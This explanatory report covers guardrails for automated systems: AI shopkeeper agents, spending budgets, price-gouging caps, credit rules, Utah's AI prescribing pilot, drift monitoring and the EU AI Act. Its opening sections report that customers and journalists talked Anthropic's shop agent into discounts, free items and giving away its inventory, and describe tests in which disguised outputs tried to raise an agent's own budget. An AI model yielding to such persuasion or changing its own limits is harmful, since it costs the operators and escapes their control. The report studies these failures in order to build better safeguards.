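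In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude set prices, chose what to stock and talked to customers, mostly Anthropic staff. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claude quoted prices without checking its costs and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Staff talked it into discount codes and free items. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced that it would drop discount codes, then brought them back within days.

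A guard could have enforced some limits the agent couldn't keep to. For example, the checkout could have refused any price below cost plus 10%, however persuasive the customer was. The check would have needed only a reliable record of what the shop paid for each item.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer versions of Claude and gave the agent better tools, including a display of what each item had cost. The agent still couldn't make payments itself, so a person had to check every purchase. The shop's results improved, and weeks with a loss became rare.

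Anthropic also added a second agent as "chief executive", partly to restrain the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item, where a discount gives up only part of it. A limit on discounts alone would have missed this shift. It would be better to cap everything the shop gives away:

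discounts + refunds + store credits + cost of free items ≤ monthly allowance.

Anthropic thinks the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. The chief executive had announced a rule against prices with a margin under 50%, but only in a chat message, and no software enforced it. Procedures worked better, and the shopkeeper's quotes became more realistic when Anthropic prompted it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

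Requiring approval for purchases protects the shop's cash but not its stock. Anthropic later let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom, and they persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a real store in San Francisco. Luna has a budget of $100,000 and a credit card, and the company's staff still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. Judging by the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), these controls don't seem to have prevented every bad order. Approval thresholds have the same gap as Citigroup's limit on single orders. If staff reviewed only purchases above $500, an agent could spend the whole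 $100,000 in 200 purchases of $500 without any review. An approval threshold also needs a limit on the total, and limits for each type of product would help prevent excess orders of a single item.

Such agents are now moving into ordinary businesses. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced an app in which Claude can buy supplies for small companies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026).

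### Testing an agent's budget

Ma and Wu tested whether a budget holds when agents plan their own work and the system crashes or changes partway through. Their agents train a simulated robot to fold shirts. The budget is in simulated GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. At every point in the record, the system must satisfy

settled cost + cost of work in progress ≤ budget.

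Before each stretch of training, the system also sets aside enough to evaluate the result. If B is the budget, H the cost so far, e the cost of evaluation and r the cost of one more training step, it may take at most

(B − H − e) ÷ r

further steps, rounded down. Suppose it has used 12 of 20 GPU-hours, evaluation costs 0.2, and a quarter-hour step on four processors costs 1. It can afford seven more steps. If the system restarts with eight processors, each step costs 2 and it can afford only three.

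Ma and Wu ran the system 50 times at each of four budgets. The target was for the robot to succeed in 95% of attempts.

| Budget (GPU-hours) | Average used | Runs that reached the target | Robot's average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19.4 | 0 of 50 | 62% |
| 40 | 39.6 | 0 of 50 | 71% |
| 80 | 80.0 | 0 of 50 | 92% |
| 160 | 103.0 | 50 of 50 | 96% |

No run exceeded its budget at any recorded point, except by tiny rounding errors. In another 40 runs, the researchers crashed the system and restarted it with a different number of processors or a different step length, and all of them also stayed within 20 GPU-hours. Runs stayed within the three smaller budgets as reliably as the largest, but none of those three was enough to complete the task.

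The agents also couldn't raise their own budget, because a person sets it before the run and the software rejects any model output that tries to change it. The researchers tried 176 forbidden or out-of-range outputs, including some that disguised a protected setting with unusual capitals or buried it inside other data, and the software handled all of them correctly. They note that these checks would not stop a program with direct access to the files.

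The system recovered the right result after all 240 crashes that the researchers caused, but in 30 cases it repeated a request to the planning software. The repeated requests did no harm because the planner gave the same answer each time. If a repeated request had been a purchase, the system might have bought the item twice.

The tests cover one simulator with a planner that follows fixed rules, so they provide little evidence of how a language model would behave under a budget. The limit also applies to the system's own records, not to a bill. A company that lets an agent buy things could add a limit that doesn't depend on those records, such as a prepaid card that holds only the month's budget. If the agent's software then miscounted its spending, the company could lose no more than the amount on the card, as long as the card can't be overdrawn or refilled automatically.

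## Keeping automated prices, credit and prescriptions within the law

The online shop sets its own cap on offers, so it can also decide how to count them. When a statute sets the limit, the company has to work out what each legal term means for its software, and a court may later disagree. The code usually ends up looser than the law in some places and stricter in others.

### Emergency price caps

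Once an official has declared an emergency, California forbids sellers to raise the prices of many goods and services by more than 10%, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. The protections also extend to hotel rooms, rental housing and building work, as Cal OES's *Price Gouging*, a page from the state's emergency services office, explains. If a hotel room cost $200 a night before the emergency, the bound is

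price ≤ 1.10 × reference price = 1.10 × $200 = $220.

If the hotel's pricing model outputs a price of $310, the guard cuts it to $220. Cutting the price works better here than blocking it, because blocking would make the room unavailable when people need it most.

To apply this formula, the guard needs data on where and when the cap applies, the reference price, and any exception that covers the sale.

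The President, the Governor or the executive officer of a city or county can trigger the cap, and it takes effect immediately. Cal OES publishes a table of protected counties, but the California Association of Realtors' *Quick Guide Price Gouging Law and Residential Rental Properties* warns that the table omits emergencies declared by local governments. The guide adds that the law may also protect people in neighbouring counties. A guard that only looks up a property's county in the state's table will therefore miss some places where the cap applies.

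The dates also vary. After the storms of late December 2025, Cal OES listed protections in Los Angeles and five other counties as lasting until 22 June 2026. If the guard loses its connection to the official list, it should keep the cap in place, because charging too little for a few days does less harm than overcharging evacuees.

The guard has to store the reference price when the emergency begins and keep it fixed. If it used yesterday's price instead, the model could raise the price by 10% every day and reach $310 on the fifth day without the guard refusing any increase. The guard also needs a rule for which price counts when a room normally costs $200 on a Tuesday and $280 on a Saturday. The cap has to cover the whole bill, or a $220 room could come with a new $60 cleaning fee.

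Exceptions cause the most trouble. According to the National Law Review, a seller of food or consumer goods may exceed the 10% limit if the increase comes directly from certain costs, but the price must then be no more than 10% above the seller's cost plus its customary markup. Suppose a shop buys an air purifier for $120 and sells it for $200, and the supplier's price rises to $170 during a fire. If "markup" means the usual $80, the limit is 1.10 × (170 + 80) = $275. If it means the usual 67%, the limit is about $312. A shop that began selling purifiers only after the declaration is instead limited to 50% above cost, or $255.

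A guard could apply the plain 10% cap automatically and let a person approve a higher price after checking the invoices. Such a guard is stricter than the law, and an honest seller may lose money while waiting for approval. But the guard doesn't have to decide which costs count.

Demand models push prices towards the cap just when it applies. They are trained on past bookings, in which customers paid more when many people were searching and few rooms were free, and a wildfire causes both conditions. The model may be right that some evacuees would pay $310, but the law forbids that price anyway, so retraining the model to predict demand more accurately wouldn't help.

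### Airbnb and the Los Angeles fires

Airbnb offers hosts a tool called Smart Pricing that automatically adjusts their prices according to demand. In July 2025 the city of Los Angeles sued the company over prices after that January's wildfires. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the complaint alleged prices rose by more than 10% at at least 2,000 properties between 7 and 17 January, before Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing in Los Angeles and Ventura counties.

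Airbnb disputes the claims. It pointed to its aid efforts and said the state's attorney general had praised its work to inform hosts of the 10% limit, according to the Daily Journal's *LA says Airbnb didn't do enough to halt price-gouging* (2025). It also argued in court that hosts set the prices, but the city alleges that Airbnb sets and advertises them when Smart Pricing is on.

In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026). By then the city was alleging unlawful increases at 2,600 or more properties. The court held that the complaint adequately alleges violations of the state's price-gouging law and the city's own code, but the city still has to prove its allegations. It is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and restitution.

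Another rental company, Blueground, has already paid full restitution for fire survivors, plus $1.2 million for the city and county, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026).

Disabling Smart Pricing stops the model from raising prices, but a host can still type in $310. An alert telling hosts about the limit works only if they act on it. A guard that checked each price just before it appeared on the site would cover both the model's prices and those typed in by hosts. It would also work whether the host or Airbnb legally sets the price, which the two sides dispute. Airbnb would still need a way for hosts to show that an exception applies.

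### Credit rules that apply to one decision

A guardrail can check each price individually, but it can check only some credit rules one application at a time. Other credit rules concern the pattern of a lender's decisions, so checking them requires looking at many applications together.

| Rule | What a guard can check | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited inputs | No banned field reaches the model | Other fields that stand in for the banned one |
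| Reasons for refusal | Every refusal has a reason that fits the application | Whether that reason really lowered the score |
| Rate ceiling | The yearly cost of the loan is below the limit | Charges left out of the calculation |
| Differences between groups | Approval rates over a period | Why the rates differ |

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, sex, age or national origin, among other grounds, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The simplest bound is to keep those fields out of the model. As an inference guardrail, an engineer can check the list of features, then change an applicant's sex in a test file and confirm that the decision stays the same. But a model without these fields may still infer much of the same information from an address or a shopping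 history.

US lenders generally also have to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A guard can hold back any refusal that lacks a reason, or whose reason contradicts the file, such as "income too low" for one of that month's highest-earning applicants. It can't easily check whether the stated reason is the one that led to the refusal. A new model version makes this problem worse if the software still picks from a list of reasons written for the old version, because it may then cite factors that the new model barely uses.

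A rate ceiling is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because the guard can check it using only the terms of the loan, provided that the lender counts the right charges. Suppose the ceiling is 36% a year, including fees, and a lender charges 30% interest and a $100 fee on a $1,000 loan repaid after one year. The interest alone is within the ceiling, but with the fee the borrower pays $400, or 40%.

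### Differences between groups

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In both groups, it approves 80% of applicants with higher incomes and 30% of those with lower incomes.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | 48 of 60 approved | 24 of 30 approved |
| Lower income | 12 of 40 approved | 21 of 70 approved |
| Total | 60 of 100 approved | 45 of 100 approved |

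Group B's approval rate is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 times group A's. The gap arises even though the lender treats people with similar incomes alike.

The ratio can also change when neither the model nor the policy does. If 50 of group B's applicants had higher incomes, the lender would approve 40 + 15 = 55 of them, and the ratio would be 0.92. A change in who applies could therefore push the ratio below a threshold of 0.8. (That number comes from US guidelines on hiring, not from credit law.)

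A guard could bring the ratio back to 0.8 by approving three more applicants from group B, but it would have to choose them by group, which the ban on discrimination forbids. The lender could instead approve 40% of all lower-income applicants rather than 30%, which would give group A 64 approvals and group B 52, a ratio of 0.81. That would mean 11 more loans to people with lower incomes, some of whom may not repay. A person has to weigh that risk, so an alert is again the better response.

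Whether a ratio of 0.75 is a legal problem depends on the place, the product and the date. A neutral rule has a "disparate impact" if it disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the lender intended. Under a disparate-impact test, the lender would usually have to show that its income rule meets a genuine business need, and it could still lose if a less harmful rule would meet that need equally well.

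Federal regulators have largely abandoned the disparate-impact test for credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included it since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The bureau reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and that this phrase doesn't cover the effects of an action. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

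Opponents have challenged the CFPB's rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

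The CFPB notes that the change also leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws in place, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The guard would have the same problem if it approved three more people from group B, though the lender in the example could avoid it by relaxing its rule for everyone.

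A lender that operates in several states therefore needs to record which law each bound comes from, which loans it covers and when it took effect. It should probably keep measuring approval rates even where the federal test no longer applies, because the courts may restore the test and a sudden change in the ratio can also be an early sign of a fault in the model or the data.

### Utah's list of acne treatments

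Some legal limits are lists of permitted actions. In a one-year pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, software from Nolla Health issues initial acne prescriptions to adults without an office visit. The software examines facial photographs and clinical data and can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

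The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* names three treatments that patients apply to the skin: tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system may not order any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also block or refer certain patients, such as minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with severe acne. If L is the list, the bound is

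treatment ∈ L, and no exclusion applies to the patient.

Engineers can test a bound like this completely. Eight treatments and six yes-or-no exclusions, for example, give 8 × 2⁶ = 512 combinations, which a program can check in a moment. If a new version of the model outputs isotretinoin, the guard blocks it because it isn't on the list. The company can't add it through a model update either, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to offer only what its approved proposal specifies and requires all parties to sign any amendment.

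Nobody can list every case in which a treatment suits a patient. To check suitability, the guard would have to determine whether the rash is acne, how bad it is and what the patient has already tried. That would be a second diagnosis, which could be wrong or drift like the first. The list of allowed treatments doesn't check suitability, so every prescription could be on it and still be a poor choice. But a poor choice among mild creams usually does less harm than a wrong prescription for isotretinoin.

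Utah's separate pilots for repeat prescriptions have the same gap. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacists' magazine, quotes the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

The exclusions are also less reliable than the list. The system could check a patient's age against an identity document, but it may have to rely on the patient's own answer about pregnancy. It excludes patients whose acne severity score exceeds 3.5, and that score seems to come from the system's own assessment. If photographs from a new phone camera made the model underrate severe acne, the model and the exclusion would fail together (a common-cause failure), although the patient would still get only a cream from the list.

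Physicians check the choices that the list can't, but their review loosens as the pilot grows. The two accounts of the stages disagree, perhaps because Utah's describes this type of pilot in general:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
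| Second | Daily review after the fact, for 500 patients | Weekly review after the fact |
| Third | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

According to Utah's account, the system can move to the second stage only after it has reached a certain number of patients, physicians have agreed with it at least 95% of the time, and it has missed no exclusions across hundreds of cases. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

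The requirement to miss no exclusions is weaker evidence than it looks, because only people who should be turned away test it. If the first 200 include 20 such people, a system that misses one in ten of them would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. Drift that begins in the third stage is harder to notice. If the system makes ten poor choices in a month and physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. After a severe adverse event, the company must have physicians review every prescription again, but this starts only once someone has recognized the harm.

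Utah has already tightened the rules for Doctronic. Its system used to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so a group of drugs with only ten prescriptions could have qualified because of prescriptions in other groups. Now each group needs 250 of its own. Utah also removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list. Because the list is closed, regulators can remove a drug without anyone retraining the model.

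The acne pilot could keep to Utah's list and still violate federal law, which a state can't waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration may have needed to review it before it prescribed anything. Utah says its agreements apply only to state rules and don't interfere with the agency's authority.

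## Testing guardrails, watching activations and revising bounds

A guard is software and can contain errors, so a team has to test it before release. Once the guard is running, its activations (the times it changes, blocks or flags a proposed action) can show that the model has drifted. The team also has to keep the limits up to date without letting them drift too.

### Tests before release

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
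| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary cases | Whether the code follows the rule as written | Whether the rule is the right one |
| Replay of past data with injected drift | How soon the guard would react to a particular change | How people would have responded to different actions |
| Simulation | How the guard and the system affect each other over time | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Deliberate failure of the guard's inputs | Whether the guard fails in the way the team chose | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
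| Trial in which the guard records but doesn't act | How often it would intervene on live data | What happens after it intervenes |

SE-ML advises teams to list the constraints at design time and write each one as an explicit, testable guardrail. For the online shop's cap of 10,000 customers a month, the boundary tests could include these:

- With 9,999 customers counted, the guard allows an offer to a new customer.
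- With 10,000 counted, it refuses one.
- With 10,000 counted, it allows a second offer to a customer who has already had one, because the rule counts people.
- With 9,999 counted and two new customers proposed at the same instant, it allows exactly one.
- At midnight on the first of the month, the count returns to zero, once.

If a programmer types "less than" instead of "at most", the shop will stop at 9,999 customers, and only a test at the boundary will reveal the mistake. The team should also generate thousands of random sequences of proposals and check that none ends with more than 10,000 customers. This can expose combinations nobody thought to list.

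For a replay, the shop runs last year's data through the policy and the guard, then alters the data and runs it again. It might add a constant to every churn score, blank a field in some records, or swap in the supplier's new model. Leest and colleagues found studies that simulate drift this way to decide which metric to watch and where to set the alert. Suppose adding 0.05 to every score raises the number of customers selected from 8,000 to 9,500 a month, and adding 0.1 raises it to 13,000. The larger shift reaches the cap on day 24, but the smaller one never does, so the team knows it needs an alert below the cap.

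In a simulation, unlike a replay, the guard's response changes what happens next. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers in autonomous driving typically use simulation to expose unsafe edge cases in their rules, then use the same rules as monitors on the road. But a simulator can be wrong, as it was for the delivery robot described earlier, which stayed within its limit in simulation but not in reality.

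The team tests the guard's inputs by disconnecting, delaying, freezing and corrupting them one at a time. A test with blank fields would probably have exposed the fault behind the Google Cloud outage of June 2025. Frozen values are harder to handle than missing ones because they look plausible. If the offer count sticks at 6,200, the guard will approve offers for the rest of the month. The guard can avoid this by checking when the count last changed, or by comparing it with the email service's own total. The team should also corrupt a table that the model and the guard share, to see whether both fail.

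Finally, the guard can run on live proposals and record what it would have done. If it wrongly refuses none of 300,000 good proposals, the true rate of wrong refusals is probably below 1 in 100,000, assuming that the proposals are independent. But a month with little drift provides almost no evidence that the guard would catch drift. The trial also can't show whether the calling software will keep retrying after a refusal. Letting the guard act on a small share of decisions first would reveal that with little disruption. If the guard is replacing an older one, the old one should stay in force during the trial.

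### Activations as a sign of drift

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.5% of them normally activate the guard. The team should expect 50 activations a day. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 7.

A day with 80 activations is more than four standard deviations above the average. By chance alone, the guard would reach 80 on about one day in 18,000, or once in 50 years.

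Real decisions are often not independent. If one odd product page affects ten customers at a time, so that activations come in groups of ten, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is 22. The daily count would then reach 80 on about 13% of ordinary days. The team should therefore measure how much the count varies instead of relying on the formula.

The number of activations responds strongly to drift because only extreme proposals trigger the guard. Suppose a policy's proposed discounts follow a normal distribution, with 0.5% of them above the cap. If drift raises the average by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share above the cap rises to almost 0.9%, or about 88 activations a day. The average discount would show the same shift even more clearly, but many teams don't track it, and the guard has to detect activations anyway.

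The total number of activations can hide a problem with one rule. If a rule that normally activates twice a day activates 15 times, the total rises only from 50 to 63, which is less than two standard deviations. Counting each rule's activations separately makes the change obvious, but monitoring more counts also produces more false alarms.

A fall in activations can also indicate a problem. The model may have drifted towards proposals that are too conservative, or somebody may have disconnected the guard. To tell the difference, the team can send the guard a few forbidden test proposals every day and check that it blocks them.

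Activations also can't reveal concept drift that leaves the proposed actions unchanged.

### Tracing a 22% rise in offers

An activation doesn't identify its cause. Leest and colleagues work through a constructed investigation at their online shop:

1. The number of offers rises by 22% in a week, which sets off an alert. The marketing team can't explain the rise.
2. The machine-learning team can't check the model's accuracy because the labels arrive a month late. The model retrained four days earlier, so it should be up to date. But the average of the user-activity feature has dropped, and customers who seem less active get higher churn scores.
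3. The team looks for outside causes. There were no public holidays, and the mix of ages hasn't changed. A competitor's campaign should affect particular groups, such as young adults, but activity has fallen equally in all of them.
4. The team traces the activity feature back to the table of user sessions and finds a message about a software update. The update records the length of each session in a new field and leaves the old field empty on about 35% of events. The script that builds the feature drops any session without a length, so customers look less active than they are.
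5. The team reruns the system on a copy of the data from before the update. Activity, churn scores and offers all return to normal.

The last step is weaker evidence than it seems, because the older copy predates everything else that happened that week. The rerun would also have looked normal if customers really had become less active. A better test would be to fill the empty field in the current data with values from the new field and rerun the system. If offers then return to normal, the update caused the problem.

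The shop's cap would not have caught this fault. If the shop normally sends 8,000 offers, a 22% rise brings the total to 9,760, still below the cap of 10,000. Leest and colleagues class the alert as an application guardrail, but a comparison with the previous week is a nominal check, because it shows only that something is unusual. The comparison also works only if the change is sudden. If the update had reached customers gradually over five weeks, offers would have risen by about 4% a week, and probably nobody would have investigated.

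Retraining the model before finding the cause could have made matters worse. The new model would learn that low recorded activity is normal, so the number of offers would fall back and the alert would stop, although the data were still wrong. When somebody repaired the field, customers would look very active and the shop would send too few offers.

### How a guard can hide the fault it contains

When a guard works well, outcomes look normal, so users' complaints reveal less about problems with the model. Abdelkader and colleagues asked 30 practitioners how they find out that a model isn't working properly. The most common answer was feedback from users, with 19 mentions, ahead of monitoring tools with 16. But if a guard reduces a proposed 35% discount to 20%, the customer has no reason to complain about the model's proposal.

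Blocking a decision also removes evidence of how it would have turned out. If a lender's guard refuses every loan above a certain size to a new customer, the lender never learns whether those borrowers would have repaid. It can measure the model's accuracy only on the loans it made, and the model may be failing mainly on the loans the guard refused.

Retraining can then build the guard's behaviour into the model. If the next discount model learns to imitate past discounts from records that contain only what customers received, it will learn never to propose more than 20%. Activations will drop to zero, which looks like an improvement, but the model has only copied the cap and may still choose the wrong customers. If the shop later lowers the cap to 15%, the model will keep proposing discounts of up to 20% until the shop retrains it.

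Sculley and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a model influences which data it is later trained on. They warn that these feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as they may if the model is updated infrequently.

The most important remedy is to record both the original proposal and the action the system carried out, as recommended earlier. Each record should also contain the rule that applied, its limit at the time, the model version and the data the guard used. Engineers can then judge the model's health from its proposals and learn the effects of actions from those the system carried out. A chart of both totals would show the shop's proposals climbing from 8,000 to 25,000 while its offers stayed at 10,000.

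Records can't supply the missing labels. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the system's choices or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. A team can randomise only among permitted actions, because randomly letting through decisions that a hard bound forbids would defeat the bound. Suppose the model selects 25,000 customers and the shop chooses 10,000 of them by lottery. The other 15,000 form a comparison group. If 3,000 of that group leave over the next month, the shop learns that only about a fifth of the customers the model selected were at risk. But if the model still ranks customers well, the lottery prevents the shop from helping those most at risk first.

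### Stale limits, alert fatigue and overrides

Limits go out of date even when the guardrail works correctly. If the shop grows to 200,000 customers, a cap of 10,000 covers only 5% of them instead of the intended 10%. Computing the cap from the official number of accounts each month would avoid this. Other limits depend on a budget or a law that can change, so each limit needs an owner and a review date.

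Teams often neglect this kind of upkeep. Sculley and colleagues observed that researchers and engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought and may not consider testing it important. A limit is usually one line of configuration, and a misplaced zero there can do as much harm as an error in the code.

SE-ML recommends treating any violation in production as an incident and analysing its root cause. This makes sense for a bound that is almost never breached, such as a ban on a particular medicine. It is impractical for a guard that activates 50 times a day, since even five minutes on each activation would take more than four hours. If only one of the 50 reveals a real fault, the person checking them will soon expect every alert to be harmless. It would be better to investigate every breach of a critical bound and, for other bounds, only changes in the activation rate and a random sample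 of cases.

Routine overrides have a similar effect. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. If staff approve 98% of the cases that a guard refers to them, either the limit is too tight or the staff are not really checking. The team can find out which by having a second person review a sample without seeing the first decision. If the second reviewer also approves nearly all of them, the limit probably needs to change. Leest and colleagues found studies that track whether people follow, override or selectively apply a model's predictions. Teams should track responses to a guard's decisions in the same way, recording who made each override and why.

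The people whose work a guardrail obstructs have the strongest reason to loosen it, and sometimes they are right. Uber had a real engineering problem when it disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, but it removed a protection without an adequate replacement. For most spending and volume caps, it is sensible to let anyone on duty tighten a limit in an emergency. Loosening it should require approval from somebody outside the team that runs the model, a replay test of the new limit, and an end date on which the software automatically restores the old limit. Tightening needs more care when a system has to act, because a stricter limit can leave it without a safe option.

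US bank regulators recommend something similar for models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective and the standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior analyst who may only comment on a limit lacks at least the standing.

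### Limits that follow recent data

Limits that are recomputed automatically can drift along with the model, even though recomputing seems to solve the problem of stale limits. Suppose the shop sends 2,000 offers a week and drift raises that number by 10% every week. One guard has a fixed weekly limit of 2,500. Another sets its limit each week at 20% above the previous week's total.

| Week | Offers proposed | Fixed limit | Recomputed limit |
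| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 2,662 | 2,500 | 2,904 |
| 6 | 3,543 | 2,500 | 3,865 |
| 10 | 5,187 | 2,500 | 5,659 |

The fixed limit trips in week 3, but the recomputed limit never does, even though by week 10 the shop is sending more than two and a half times as many offers as at the start. The recomputed limit would catch a sudden jump of 30%, so it is still useful as an alert. But the shop also needs a fixed ceiling above it that only a person can change.

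A longer window delays the problem without removing it. If the guard compared each week with the average of the previous ten, it would catch growth of 10% a week but miss slower growth.

### What adaptive conformal methods guarantee

Some quantities in a guard, such as the margin it allows for a model's errors, have to change with the data. Conformal methods set this margin from past errors. If 90% of a model's recent distance estimates were within 2 metres of the truth, the guard allows for an error of up to 2 metres in the next estimate. This margin should be wide enough about 90% of the time if the new data resemble the old, but drift breaks that assumption.

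Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. If α is the target miss rate, the method keeps a working value αₜ and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ produces a wider interval. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels nine successes.

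The long-run miss rate reaches the target whatever happens to the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval covers every possible value, so the next outcome can't be a miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and αₜ falls. Since αₜ can't wander far, misses and successes have to balance at the target rate. After T outcomes,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (Tγ).

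With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181 ÷ T. After 1,000 outcomes, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, which is 18 percentage points above the target. The bound narrows to one percentage point only after 18,100 outcomes.

The method did better than this worst case on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much the prices of 12 stocks would fluctuate. They show four in detail, and they chose these because a fixed method clearly failed on them. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance. The fixed method's coverage moved far from the target, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

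None of this guarantees that the interval is right at a particular moment. After a sudden change, the method could miss 23 times in a row before αₜ fell below 0. The misses could also all occur in the most dangerous situations. A method that gave an unlimited interval 90% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time would be useless despite having exactly the right miss rate. A guard that permits only actions that are safe across the whole interval would refuse nearly everything whenever the interval became unlimited.

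A larger step size makes the method adapt faster but makes the intervals less stable. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts to changes in the size of the shift and limits errors over shorter periods. The comparable result from 2021 held only if the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular kind of random process and the model was never refit. The newer result drops these conditions, but deriving a limit on the miss rate from it still requires the data to behave fairly smoothly.

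Sudden shifts remain difficult. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested several methods on simulated data that changed abruptly after 250 observations. With the original update rule, the older approaches met the 90% target on average, but in one setting their intervals ranged from a third wider than the new method's to more than twice as wide. A guard that used the wider intervals would block more good actions.

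All these methods need prompt feedback, and they adjust only the estimate of error. Such a method can estimate how far off a car's distance sensor may be, but engineers still have to decide how close the car may come to a pedestrian.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places monitoring duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed and sell or use them under their own name. Four articles matter most for guardrails:

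| Article | Main duties of the provider |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system that keeps learning |
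| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |

None of these articles specifically requires a hard limit on what a system does. A guardrail is one way to reduce a risk under Article 9, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is relevant to staff who approve almost everything.

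The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Article 113 entry into force and application*, the requirements in Articles 9, 14 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the text of the three articles didn't change.

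Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, because it is not among the Act's postponed parts. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules defining high-risk systems and the requirements providers must monitor against don't apply until later. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Lenders may build the plan into monitoring they already do under financial law if it gives equivalent protection.

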